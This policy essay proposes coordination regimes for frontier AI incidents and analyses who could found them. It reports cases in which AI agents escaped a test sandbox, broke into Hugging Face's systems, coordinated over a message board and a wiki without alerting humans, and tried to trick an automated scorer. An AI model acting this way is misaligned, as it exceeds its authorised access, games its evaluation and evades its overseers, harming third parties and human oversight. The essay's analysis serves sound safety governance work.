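# Who could start a coordination regime for frontier AI incidents: developers' consortia, cloud providers or pairs of governments

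## What coordinating on an AI incident means, and what happened without it in 2026

Frontier AI systems are the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them. These frontier developers increasingly run the models as agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps, writing code and operating other software. An AI incident is an event in which a frontier AI system causes serious harm, or acts outside its authorised limits with serious potential for harm. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident, but somebody stopped it or it happened to do no harm.

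An AI incident often involves more than one organisation. The developer can switch the model off, the company under attack can close its own systems, the cloud provider that rents out the computing power can cut the connection, and a government can warn its counterparts abroad. A coordination regime is a standing set of rules, contacts and procedures that organisations use to warn each other, respond together and learn from the failure. Nuclear power and infectious disease have such regimes, but frontier AI has none that covers developers, cloud providers and governments together. The candidates to start one are a consortium of AI developers, the cloud providers, and a pair of governments.

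### What a coordination regime does

Most safety work on frontier AI is prevention. Developers test a model's capabilities before release, limit what users may do with it, and set thresholds above which they promise extra safeguards. A coordination regime takes over when those measures have failed. It also differs from an incident database, which collects accounts of past failures so researchers can look for patterns that may help engineers later. Such a database is no use to a company that needs to find out immediately whose agent is on its servers.

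The work of a regime divides into six functions:

- Detect: somebody notices that a system is acting outside its limits.
- Notify: whoever noticed tells those who could suffer harm or could help, at a known address and within a known time.
- Classify: the parties settle what kind of event it is and how serious, in terms they all use.
- Contain: those with the power to do so stop the system and close the routes it used.
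- Investigate: somebody establishes the cause from preserved evidence, preferably somebody other than the system's owner.
- Share lessons: others who run similar systems learn enough to fix the same weakness in their own.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds parts of this coordination in older regimes, all of which settled who contacts whom before an emergency. The International Health Regulations set deadlines for states to report disease outbreaks. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear events, so that an operator and a foreign regulator don't have to argue over terms during an emergency. In the United States, designated lead agencies convene the owners and operators of critical infrastructure in each sector through standing channels.

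### Why organisations prepare too little

Mengesha's explanation for why AI has no such regime starts from the premise that prevention will sometimes fail. He argues that even safeguards that are about 99% reliable are unlikely to contain every failure in a complex system of people and machines. If a safeguard works 99% of the time and trials are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 trials is 63%, and developers now launch agents by the tens of thousands. Mengesha would put additional effort into preparing for failure, but he does not argue for spending less on prevention, which he thinks still gives the best expected return for existential risks.

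Mengesha then argues that responding takes several organisations, because regulators, infrastructure operators, AI laboratories and cloud providers each control part of the problem and none has authority over the whole. Developers' published safety policies contain triggers, named decision-makers and promises to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, but these govern only the developer's own conduct. He expects that in a crisis the important conversations between organisations will either happen for the first time or happen between people who do not know how the others make decisions.

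The economic premise is that readiness benefits everyone, but its provider bears the cost. A company that writes down what it will do when a given alarm sounds gives up some freedom in dealing with competitors and regulators, and it has to maintain monitoring and specialist staff. If it sets the alarm too sensitively, false alarms discredit the whole scheme, and if it sets the alarm too loosely, harm builds up unnoticed. The protection also reaches rivals, customers and the public, whether or not they contributed. Suppose readiness costs one organisation *c* and brings a benefit *b* to each of *n* organisations. The group gains whenever *nb* exceeds *c*, but a self-interested member prepares only when *b* alone exceeds *c*. When *c* lies between *b* and *nb*, nobody prepares. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites experimental games about climate tipping points in which cooperation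 collapsed once the players no longer knew where the threshold lay, although they all preferred the cooperative outcome.

These premises imply that organisations will prepare too little. The argument rests on incentives, without figures for what developers spend on incident response, and it probably understates how much developers themselves stand to lose. After the incident described below, OpenAI paused part of its training and held back its largest planned run, at what OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls significant cost to its research. A company that can expect losses on that scale has selfish reasons to catch its own failures. It has much weaker reasons to do things that mainly help others, such as warning an unrelated organisation early or publishing a near miss that nobody outside has noticed, so Mengesha's conclusion seems right for those.

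His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, where organisations would file if-then plans for each other to see, stating before a crisis what each will do if a specified event occurs. He answers the objection that nothing without enforcement can guarantee compliance by arguing that it is better to start with an imperfect mechanism than to wait for a perfect one, because institutions have to learn by practice. That is plausible, though it has not yet been tested in AI, and he concedes that firms may file plans they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out. He considers a global agreement unrealistic while states and firms mistrust one another. He would begin with local procedures compatible enough to connect later, and he names three possible starting points: consortia of AI laboratories, cloud infrastructure providers, and bilateral arrangements between regulators. He leaves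 the analysis of all three open.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of skill at attacking software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The tests took place in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no open path to the internet, but the agents found one through an internal server that supplied software packages. They also used that server as a message board, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents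 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Who knew what | Who told whom |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The significance of this does not reach the leaders who handle the incident of 5 July |
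| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity; responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders find that somebody has taken administrator control of the package server | OpenAI tells JFrog, which makes the server software, on 6 July; cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents are inside Hugging Face's production systems; Hugging Face detects them and shuts them out | |
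| 16 July | Hugging Face knows that an autonomous agent attacked it, but not which model or whose | Hugging Face tells the public, and says it has reported the attack to law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI has learned of the intrusion, but not of its own part in it | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its data are affected |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to ExploitGym again; it begins stopping the runs | |
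| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, and the two compare evidence |
| 21 July | | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI, whose agents were responsible for the intrusion, was asking about it as a worried customer. When OpenAI called again three days later about the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while repelling the intruder, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. Each company had part of the explanation, but they had no procedure for combining what they knew, and did so only after an alert about something that looked unrelated.

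A faster match would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because the attack was over by 13 July. It might have helped OpenAI, where the agents were still active and gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. If there had been a standing way to ask every frontier developer on 16 July to search its own logs, OpenAI might have found the agents up to three days sooner.

The better opportunity came earlier, because by 6 July OpenAI knew that agents in a cyber test had seized control of a shared server. Given what responders understood that day, it was a near miss. A regime that required near misses to be shared would have given other companies about five days' notice before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. It is hard to say how much the notice would have helped, since some of the weaknesses the agents later exploited at Hugging Face were unknown to anyone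 at the time. A warning could still have prompted closer monitoring and perhaps a search for exposed credentials, which were the starting point of the intrusion.

#### How the response scores

Hugging Face did well at detection. Its own monitoring, which uses AI to sort real signals from noise, picked up the intrusion within days. OpenAI's staff and tools noticed trouble three times before the attack, but the company misjudged its scope each time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with this failure. The company now says that the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim comes from OpenAI's own retrospective test, which METR's inquiry did not cover. OpenAI's misjudgements were an internal failure rather than a failure of coordination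 between organisations, so a coordination regime could only partly have made up for them.

Notification failed until 20 July and then happened quickly. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it saw the connection and told the public the next day. In a 28 July update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services, and said it would continue to notify the owners directly. Without a contact list, Hugging Face could still go to law enforcement, and it did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it did so without knowing who was responsible, and that it was unclear whether it would withdraw the complaint once it knew.

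The clearest failure was in classifying the incident. On 27 June OpenAI's responders treated the agents' behaviour as a side effect of a test that could continue. On 5 July they treated it as the compromise of one server, and repaired that server. Hugging Face reported a crime. OpenAI described the events as an unprecedented cyber incident on 21 July and, by 26 August, as a "warning shot" about loss of control. OpenAI observes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety and security incidents. As a result, staff who had seen the message board and staff who handled the break-in were working on what looked like different problems.

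The incident's severity was as hard to agree on as its type. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the benchmark. The harm was modest, but the capabilities the agents showed were not, and the same post suggests that an identical attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. A shared severity scale would need to rate what the agents could do separately from the damage they did, and to give the same rating regardless of who owns the model.

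Both companies contained the incident, but separately and at different speeds. Hugging Face closed the entry routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. On 19 July, OpenAI took its first steps to stop the runs about five and a half hours after the alert, and the agents extended their control of its systems in the meantime. OpenAI reported that the whole family of research models was shut down by 23 July, but then found another copy running on 29 July. Under a new rule that applies only to OpenAI, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

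Investigation went better than anything else, and it happened by invitation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises. They received about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board. OpenAI had first said that the agents broke in to obtain test solutions, but METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

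METR was open about the limits of the terms. OpenAI defined the dates in scope and could remove non-public information. The inquiry did not cover the company's handling of the incident or its planned fixes. METR took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also acknowledged that fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting. Any investigator who depends on such invitations faces that pressure. METR has since called for independent root-cause investigations. According to The Decoder, these would require the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data.

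Hugging Face met a different obstacle when it first turned to commercial frontier models for help analysing more than 17,000 recorded events. The providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the filters could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from somebody preparing one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. OpenAI later admitted the company to its trusted-access programme for cyber defenders. If the developers had agreed on a list of vetted responders in advance, Hugging Face could have used the commercial models from the first day. Such a list is among the easier things a regime could provide.

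Lessons did circulate, but late and out of order. On 24 July, eleven days after the attack, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had disclosed its exact date and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the inquiry was still running. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security officers reviewed, came out on 27 July, a month before OpenAI's full technical account. By 29 July Hugging Face had its own technical post-mortem, and Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The eventual publications were detailed and frank by industry standards, but for 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure, anyone running similar agents had only partial information to work from.

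### The Medicare portal

In the second case, the affected party was a government. According to the reported dates, an OpenAI agent gained access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September.

Those three dates are enough to score two of the six functions, detection and notification, and both scores are poor. Detection took at least six weeks. Notification took another ten to forty days, depending on when in August the discovery fell. Hugging Face, by contrast, heard from OpenAI on the day OpenAI made the connection. The cases are not fully comparable, because Hugging Face had announced its intrusion and was looking for a culprit, but they do suggest that a public victim gets a faster answer than one that may not know it is a victim. Whatever the law required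 OpenAI to report at each step, 84 days passed between the access and the notice, and any part of the Australian response that depended on hearing from OpenAI could not begin sooner. The dates are not enough to score how the two sides classified, contained or investigated the event, or what lessons they passed on.

A report that the notice went to a general inbox is unverified, but the worry behind it is reasonable. Without an agreed point of contact, a developer in California has to guess which office of a foreign government to notify that an AI agent has been in a health portal, and the office that receives the message has to guess what it means.

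### A reading from disaster research

Crisis informatics is the study of how people communicate when a disaster disrupts their usual channels. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) applies it to the Hugging Face intrusion and another 2026 episode. In the second episode, which began in May, OpenAI agents doing timed web research found a way to write to a dormant German-language programming wiki. They made around 17,000 edits there under more than 3,700 invented names, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. An outside group, the Nightingale Collective, reconstructed the activity.

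Tomer Simon, who works at Microsoft Security and earlier studied emergency communication during attacks and kidnappings, compares the agents to people who lose their sanctioned channels, gather on whatever channel is left, and improvise names, rules and a division of labour. On the package server, more than fifty agents found the board within a few hours of its first message, and they later developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to keep out of each other's way. Only a handful considered alerting a human, and none did.

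Simon works from published accounts because OpenAI has kept most of the transcripts sealed, and some readers will dispute his interpretation of the agents as similar to disaster victims. Two of his points do not depend on that parallel. He separates how well a group coordinates its actions from how accurate its beliefs are and whether it stays within its authority. The agents coordinated effectively around a false belief that a grader would inspect their transcripts for signs of cheating. Companies and governments could make a similar mistake. A regime that spreads warnings within hours will spread first accounts just as quickly, and OpenAI's first account of what its agents were trying to do did not fully hold up under METR's inquiry. Senders therefore need a way to correct early notices.

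Simon also argues that both episodes exposed a failure of coordination among the organisations responsible for the agents, as well as among the agents themselves. The public learned of each episode late and unevenly, and OpenAI has acknowledged that there is no agreed standard for disclosing such behaviour. OpenAI has since proposed its own framework, but Simon notes that this differs from a standard that all the affected organisations adopt. He wants laboratories, cloud providers and regulators to write a common procedure by consensus, with a shared definition of a reportable incident, a requirement to preserve evidence, and fixed terms for independent access to that evidence.

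His precedent is a joint procedure for using social media in emergencies, which Israeli and Jordanian responders developed in connection with a simulated earthquake. It shows that organisations can agree on a procedure across a difficult border. But both emergency services wanted to find casualties, and neither lost anything by sharing what it knew. An AI developer that reports an incident early gives its competitors, its regulators and possibly a prosecutor information they can use against it, so a consensus among developers will be harder to reach than the one Simon helped to build.

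## How a coordination regime can start with a few members

A coordination regime can start with a few organisations and let others join later. If it needed every developer, cloud provider and government to agree at the outset, it might never begin. The organisation or small group that starts the regime is called a seed actor. Whether others follow depends largely on whether the regime reaches critical mass, the smallest group size at which taking part leaves every member better off, including those that join later.

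The temptation to leave readiness to others is a problem the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that large groups usually overcome it only if someone compels members to contribute or rewards them individually for doing so. He made an exception for groups where one member gains enough to do all the work itself. Such a member is the simplest kind of seed actor. An AI developer rarely benefits that much from warning others, so an incident regime will more likely need several founders who commit together.

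In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) studied either-or choices whose value to each person depends on how many others choose the same way. He opened with ice hockey, when few professionals wore helmets. One player told a magazine that it was foolish to play without one, and that he did so because the others did. He thought that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind.

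### A worked example with seven developers

Suppose seven frontier developers could join an exchange of incident reports that only members can see. Each member gains 1 unit of value from every other member's reports and loses 2.5 units to staffing, monitoring and the legal risk of admitting failures. These figures are invented.

In a group of *m* members, each has a net gain of (*m* − 1) − 2.5. Three members would lose 0.5 each and four would gain 0.5 each, so the critical mass is four. If all seven developers take part, each gains 3.5. Having no members and having all seven are both stable, because a developer that joined alone would lose 2.5 and one that left the full group would give up 3.5.

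A developer usually has to commit before it knows what the others will do. If it thinks each of the other six will join with probability *p*, it expects to receive 6*p* units of reports and give up 2.5 units by joining, so joining is worthwhile only when *p* is above 2.5/6, or about 0.42. Seven developers that would all benefit from the regime can therefore stay out of it indefinitely if each thinks the others are only 40% likely to join.

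A safe harbour, a legal promise not to penalise good-faith reporting, would remove part of the cost. If it cut the cost to 1.5, critical mass would fall to three members and the necessary probability to 0.25.

| Members | Net gain per member, cost 2.5 | Net gain per member, cost 1.5 | Gain to each non-member if it receives the reports too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
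| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 4.5 | (nobody outside) |

Three developers could also start without a safe harbour if they were prepared to lose 0.5 each for a while. A fourth would then gain 0.5 by joining, which would give the founders a net gain too. The founders risk being left with their losses if no fourth member joins. Schelling mentions this penalty for people who join a coalition that never reaches critical mass.

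The example treats the developers as identical, but in practice they differ. Suppose one of them runs so many agents that its reports are worth 3 units to each other member. Any other developer would gain 0.5 by joining it, even if no one else did. The large developer would be worse off until it had three partners, but it could reasonably expect them to join. A single company can therefore be a seed actor if its reports are valuable enough to others, even when its first partners' reports are worth little to it.

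### When outsiders receive the reports too

All of this depends on keeping the reports within the group. If non-members also receive them, a developer that expects three others to take part gets 3 units by staying out and only 0.5 by joining. If it expects six others, it gets 6 by staying out and 3.5 by joining. Staying out is always better by 2.5 units, so a self-interested developer never joins, however many others it expects to take part. A safe harbour only reduces that advantage to 1.5 units.

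Schelling treats this situation as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. He uses *k* for the size of the smallest coalition whose members do better than if nobody had cooperated, although free riders do better still. Here *k* is four, so four developers could benefit from cooperating, but only under a contract that keeps each of them from leaving. If one leaves, its gain rises from 0.5 to 3, and the remaining three each lose 0.5.

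Restricting reports to members could leave a company in danger without a warning, because it may not be a member. A group of only frontier developers would probably not have included Hugging Face, which needed the warning most in July 2026. A compromise would be to send urgent warnings to anyone at risk and keep the detailed reports for members. If outsiders get half of the value this way, then at a cost of 2.5, joining is worthwhile only for a developer that expects all six others to be members. At a cost of 1.5, a group of five is enough. On these numbers, a safe harbour also makes it easier for members to share warnings with outsiders.

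A company could also join, read everyone else's reports and file none of its own. Schelling observes that some choices are invisible to other people, and the decision not to report a near miss is a good example. A regime that shares reports only with members therefore also needs a way to check that they contribute.

### Whether talking beforehand helps

Since joining depends on what each developer believes about the others, advance announcements might determine whether they join. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues tested this in *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), using pairs of players whose messages were not binding. They compared games without messages to games with one-way messages, where only one player announced an intention, and two-way messages, where both did.

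The comparison of one-way and two-way messages used two kinds of game. When players had a less risky choice available, two-way messages always led to the outcome that was best for both, while one-way messages did not. In the game with a cooperative strategy, one-way messages led players to the better outcome more often, and two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures.

The game in which one choice is less risky more closely resembles the seven developers' situation, because staying out of a members-only regime is safe while joining could bring a loss. For such a regime, the result supports having several founders announce together rather than one company announcing alone and hoping others join. However, the result comes from a laboratory game with two players, and developers have more complicated interests.

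*When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, by Ellingsen and Östling, discusses one such complication in a game called the stag hunt. In their version, each player gets 9 if both take the risky option and 7 if both play safe. If they differ, the safe player gets 8 and the other gets nothing. Taking the risk is the better choice only if the other player is more than 87.5% likely to do the same, a much higher threshold than 42%. The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that promises in this game carry little information. Even a player who intends to play safe will promise to take the risk, because that player gets 8 instead of 7 if the other takes it.

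Whether the same objection applies to developers depends on who receives the reports. If only members receive them, a developer that plans to stay out gains nothing when others join, so it has no reason to mislead them unless it wants rivals to waste money. If outsiders receive them too, the developer gains 1 unit for every rival it persuades to join, so it benefits from a false announcement. Ellingsen and Östling conclude from their model that messages can help groups of more than two when the players' interests coincide, each player's effort benefits the others, and effort is worth more when others make it too. Their result also requires players who think at least two steps ahead about one another. The members-only example meets the three conditions on the game itself, but the version with public reports does not, because every developer would prefer to stay out while the others join.

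### When nobody knows where the danger lies

Some duties in a regime would cost far more than filing reports. A developer might have to stop a training run because an incident could be about to get out of control, without knowing at what point that would happen. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, studied a similar problem with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each student could give up to 20 chips to a common pool, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip given paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone in the group lost €15.

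A hundred students knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In each of the other versions, a hundred students knew only a range around 150, and a computerised wheel picked the threshold after they had contributed. Everyone first announced a non-binding pledge to the whole group. The results for the exact threshold and the widest range come from an earlier experiment by the same researchers.

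| Threshold (chips) | Average pledge | Average contribution | Players who gave at least their pledge | Outcome for the ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98% | Eight avoided the loss |
| 145–155 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 80% | Four were certain to avoid it; six had a 30–80% chance |
| 140–160 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 55% | None avoided it |
| 135–165 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 46% | None avoided it |
| 100–200 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18% | One had a 7% chance; nine had none |

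Cooperation collapsed when the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20, as the researchers had predicted. An extra €1 chip costs its buyer a net €0.95, because €0.05 comes back. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 10 chips, the extra chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. With a range of 20 chips, it cuts the chance by 5 points, which is worth €0.75. Buying the extra chip stops being worthwhile once the range exceeds 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

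The pledges hardly changed. Students facing the widest range promised slightly more than anyone else but delivered about half of what they promised. This is a problem for the registry of if-then plans. Mengesha blames the collapse on players' doubts about how others would respond, but students in the failing groups could already see one another's intentions and lacked a reason to carry them out. Mengesha also writes that uncertainty about the consequences of crossing a threshold has the same effect as uncertainty about its location, but in the earlier experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), cooperation survived when only the consequences were uncertain.

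AI developers face a harder version of the problem because nobody can state the odds that a particular incident will escape control. The students knew that every value in their range was equally likely, and *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) identifies such known probabilities as a general feature of the earlier threshold studies. Published plans may still be enough for duties that take little effort, such as answering a rival's enquiry. For more burdensome duties, Barrett and Dannenberg would add enforcement modelled on the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A regime could also tie duties to events that outsiders can verify, such as an agent taking administrator control of a server. This would make a broken promise easier to prove, though it would not reveal where the danger lies.

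### The case for partial beginnings

Mengesha bases his case for starting small on two ideas from research on shared resources and climate policy. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom used the term polycentric governance for arrangements in which many decision-making bodies deal with a common problem without a single authority above them. Robert Keohane and David Victor described climate policy as a regime complex, a loosely connected set of narrower regimes with no overall hierarchy. Mengesha infers that lasting regimes often begin locally and grow through overlapping coalitions as trust builds. He does not show any particular regime developing this way, so it is better to treat this as a plausible route than as an established pattern.

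Whether a partial regime is irrelevant without the main players, as critics object, depends on what the regime is for. Schelling contrasts whaling with lighthouses. If enough ships hunt whales without limit, the ships that hold back will never benefit, however many there are, so the outcome depends on the number outside the agreement. A lighthouse needs only enough contributors to share its cost, and it works just as well for them when other ships use it without paying. Exchanging reports is more like building a lighthouse, because members learn from one another whatever outsiders do. An agreement not to run a dangerous kind of test is closer to the whaling case, since an outsider can run the test anyway.

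A missing developer matters even if the regime only shares reports. A regime without OpenAI would have received no notice of the server takeover that OpenAI found in early July. Mengesha replies that partial coordination still makes the willing members' responses more predictable to one another, citing Cooper and colleagues. However, their experiment included both of the players whose choices mattered. Mengesha's reply holds for the members, but the absent developer's incidents would still go unreported.

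Early rules may also become hard to change. Once members have built their procedures around one definition of an incident, moving to a better one takes a critical mass too, because each member will switch only if it expects enough others to do so. Latecomers may also find that the founders' interests have shaped the rules. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London institute Chatham House, describes this happening after the financial crisis of 2007–08. Advanced economies dominated the institutions that wrote the new rules, and poorer countries also hurt by the crisis had little say.

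The usual answer is to build reviews into the rules from the start, as both Mengesha and Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. The ozone treaty shows that this can work. In 2016 its members agreed the Kigali Amendment, which extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, another family of industrial gases. But governments took years to agree on it after a full draft was ready. That would be too slow for an AI regime, which is an argument for founding rules that expire unless members renew them.

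Regimes that start with a few members could also become rival blocs. Wilkinson and colleagues describe Pax Silica, a US-led coalition built around secure supply chains and economic advantage, while China strengthens its own international institutions. An incident regime that began inside one such group might remain limited to that group's members. In the worked example, with a safe harbour in place, seven developers could split into groups of four and three, and both groups would survive. Their combined gain would be 7.5 units, compared with 31.5 in a single regime. A member of the smaller group would do better by moving to the larger one, so the split would last only if politics or law prevented such moves.

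Mengesha's answer is interoperability, meaning definitions and procedures compatible enough for separate groups to exchange reports. If the two groups shared everything at no extra cost, they would recover the missing 24 units. Governments that regard each other as adversaries will not share everything, but even a narrow exchange of urgent warnings would recover some of the loss. That exchange is much easier to arrange if the two groups chose compatible terms from the start.

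### Waiting for a crisis

Founders should have a mechanism in place before a serious accident happens, even if they expect such an accident to force governments and companies to cooperate. Wilkinson and colleagues think that rapid progress on international AI governance may have to wait for a crisis, but they add that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms and "rarely create them from scratch".

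Their own examples support this only in part. The financial crisis fits best, because central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed, and the new Financial Stability Board took over from an older forum. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, governments negotiated new safety agreements through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also already existed. WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers within a day in 2017, fits as well. Britain's recently founded National Cyber Security Centre helped coordinate the domestic response, but little followed internationally, where no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. However, an independent researcher who was not part of anyone's plan stopped the spread by buying a domain name.

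COVID-19 is harder to reconcile with the argument. The World Health Organization had an emergency committee and declared an international emergency in January 2020, yet governments still acted separately. The Chatham House paper attributes this to the organisation lacking enforcement powers and having already been weakened. That explanation is reasonable, but if only institutions that respond well count as foundations, the claim is close to true by definition. The telephone hotline between Washington and Moscow is a clearer counterexample, because the two governments set it up after the Cuban missile crisis. The Kigali Amendment shows the value of having a draft ready, but no sudden crisis prompted it.

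The claim therefore seems right for arrangements that need many parties, detailed rules and technical staff, but weaker for a simple line of communication between two governments, which they can set up after a scare. Nobody can count on the right kind of crisis, either. According to the paper, lasting reform is most likely when a crisis harms all the major powers alike and its cause is beyond dispute, and the opportunity for reform soon passes. The Hugging Face intrusion did not meet those conditions, and incidents like it may be common for some time before a crisis that does.

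### Five tests for a seed actor

A founder has to be useful on the day of an incident and also has to attract members afterwards. Five tests cover both requirements, and they apply equally to developers, cloud providers and governments:

- Early knowledge: the seed actor learns of an incident while a warning can still help. For Hugging Face, that meant before 11 July.
- Coverage: the systems it can observe, or whose owners report to it, include those most likely to cause serious incidents.
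- Power to act: it can stop a system, cut a connection or order somebody else to do so, as well as pass on news.
- Reason to act when it is costly: it gains from acting, or loses by failing to act, even when the danger is uncertain and its rivals may do nothing. A published pledge does not pass this test by itself.
- Openness to later members: it can admit other organisations on terms that make joining worth their while, and it can change its rules as they arrive.

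A candidate that fails one of these conditions can still start a regime if a partner supplies what it lacks. A government can pass information to a company that would otherwise learn of an incident too late, and a cloud provider can cut off a system that a regulator cannot reach. A missing reason to act is harder to make up for, because someone else has to change the candidate's incentives through law, payment or the threat of exclusion.

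## A consortium of AI developers: what it could share and which bodies exist

Frontier developers are natural candidates to start a regime, because signs of an escaped agent often appear first in their own logs. If they started one together, it would be a consortium, an association of competing firms that share information or rules on a defined matter. Consortia differ in how much power they hold over their members:

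- An information-sharing club circulates reports, and each member decides what to do with them.
- A standards body writes common definitions and tests, which firms may adopt or ignore.
- A self-regulator also inspects its members and can penalise them. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices stockbrokers under government oversight.

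In early July 2026, a club could have told other developers that OpenAI's agents had seized a server in a cyber test. OpenAI's staff would first have had to decide that the event was worth reporting, which is easier when a standards body has already defined a reportable event. Only a self-regulator could have penalised a company that recognised such an event and did not report it.

### What a shared report would contain

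If OpenAI had warned other developers on 6 July, when it told JFrog about the takeover of the package server, a one-page report would have been enough. It could have described what staff had seen, whether the activity was continuing, which software it involved, and which traces other companies should look for. It could have left out training methods, prices and release plans, because nobody needs them in order to check a server and sharing them could cause problems under competition law.

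The first message can go out quickly only if it does not have to explain the cause. The Frontier Model Forum, the main association of frontier developers, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that deadlines which assume a finished analysis produce unreliable reports or put unrealistic burdens on the sender. A workable report would therefore come in stages. No existing body has adopted the timetable below, and its deadlines are only suggestions.

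| Stage | Contents | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | What staff saw, whether it is still happening, which software and suppliers it involves, and traces to search for | Anyone at risk, the suppliers, and a security contact at every member | 24 hours |
| Reply | Whether the recipient found the same traces | The sender | Three days |
| Update | The likely cause, corrections to the first notice, and the combined search results | Everyone who received the first notice | Two weeks |
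| Lessons | A full account, with the fixes that worked | Members in full; the public without details that would help an attacker | Two months |

The reply would be especially useful to a victim that, like Hugging Face, does not know whose agent attacked it. If victims could send a first notice too, every member would have to search its logs and answer. Members could do this only if they still had the logs and could trace an agent to its owner. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends legal requirements on both points. A consortium could write them into its membership terms without waiting for a law.

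Some details of an incident should go to fewer people than the warning does. The Frontier Model Forum has already tried this with tests of whether models could help someone make biological weapons. According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), it sorted the results into those the public should see, those only trusted experts should see, and those that should stay private. A consortium could sort techniques for breaking out of a sandbox the same way.

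Members would also need to agree on what recipients may do with a report. The Forum's current agreement permits nine uses, all related to safety and security. They include improving monitoring, designing better tests, and finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems. The list does not include passing a warning to a company outside the Forum, the use that could have helped Hugging Face.

### The Frontier Model Forum

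Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to exchange safety information, which made the Forum mainly an information-sharing body. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement as voluntary. It covers flaws in models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including the ability to act autonomously.

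An agent that seizes a server probably falls under autonomy. A test environment that a contractor has left open to the internet is harder to classify, because the flaw is in the network around the model. A member could reasonably conclude that the agreement did not cover it, yet this kind of flaw contributed to several of the escapes in 2026.

The Forum distinguishes this continuous exchange from incident reporting, in which a specified event triggers a formal notice, usually to a government. It would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, because a broad legal duty could overwhelm officials with minor reports and discourage firms from volunteering early signs of trouble. That concern is fair, but voluntary sharing works only if staff recognise near misses, and OpenAI's responders repeatedly failed to do so before the attack on Hugging Face.

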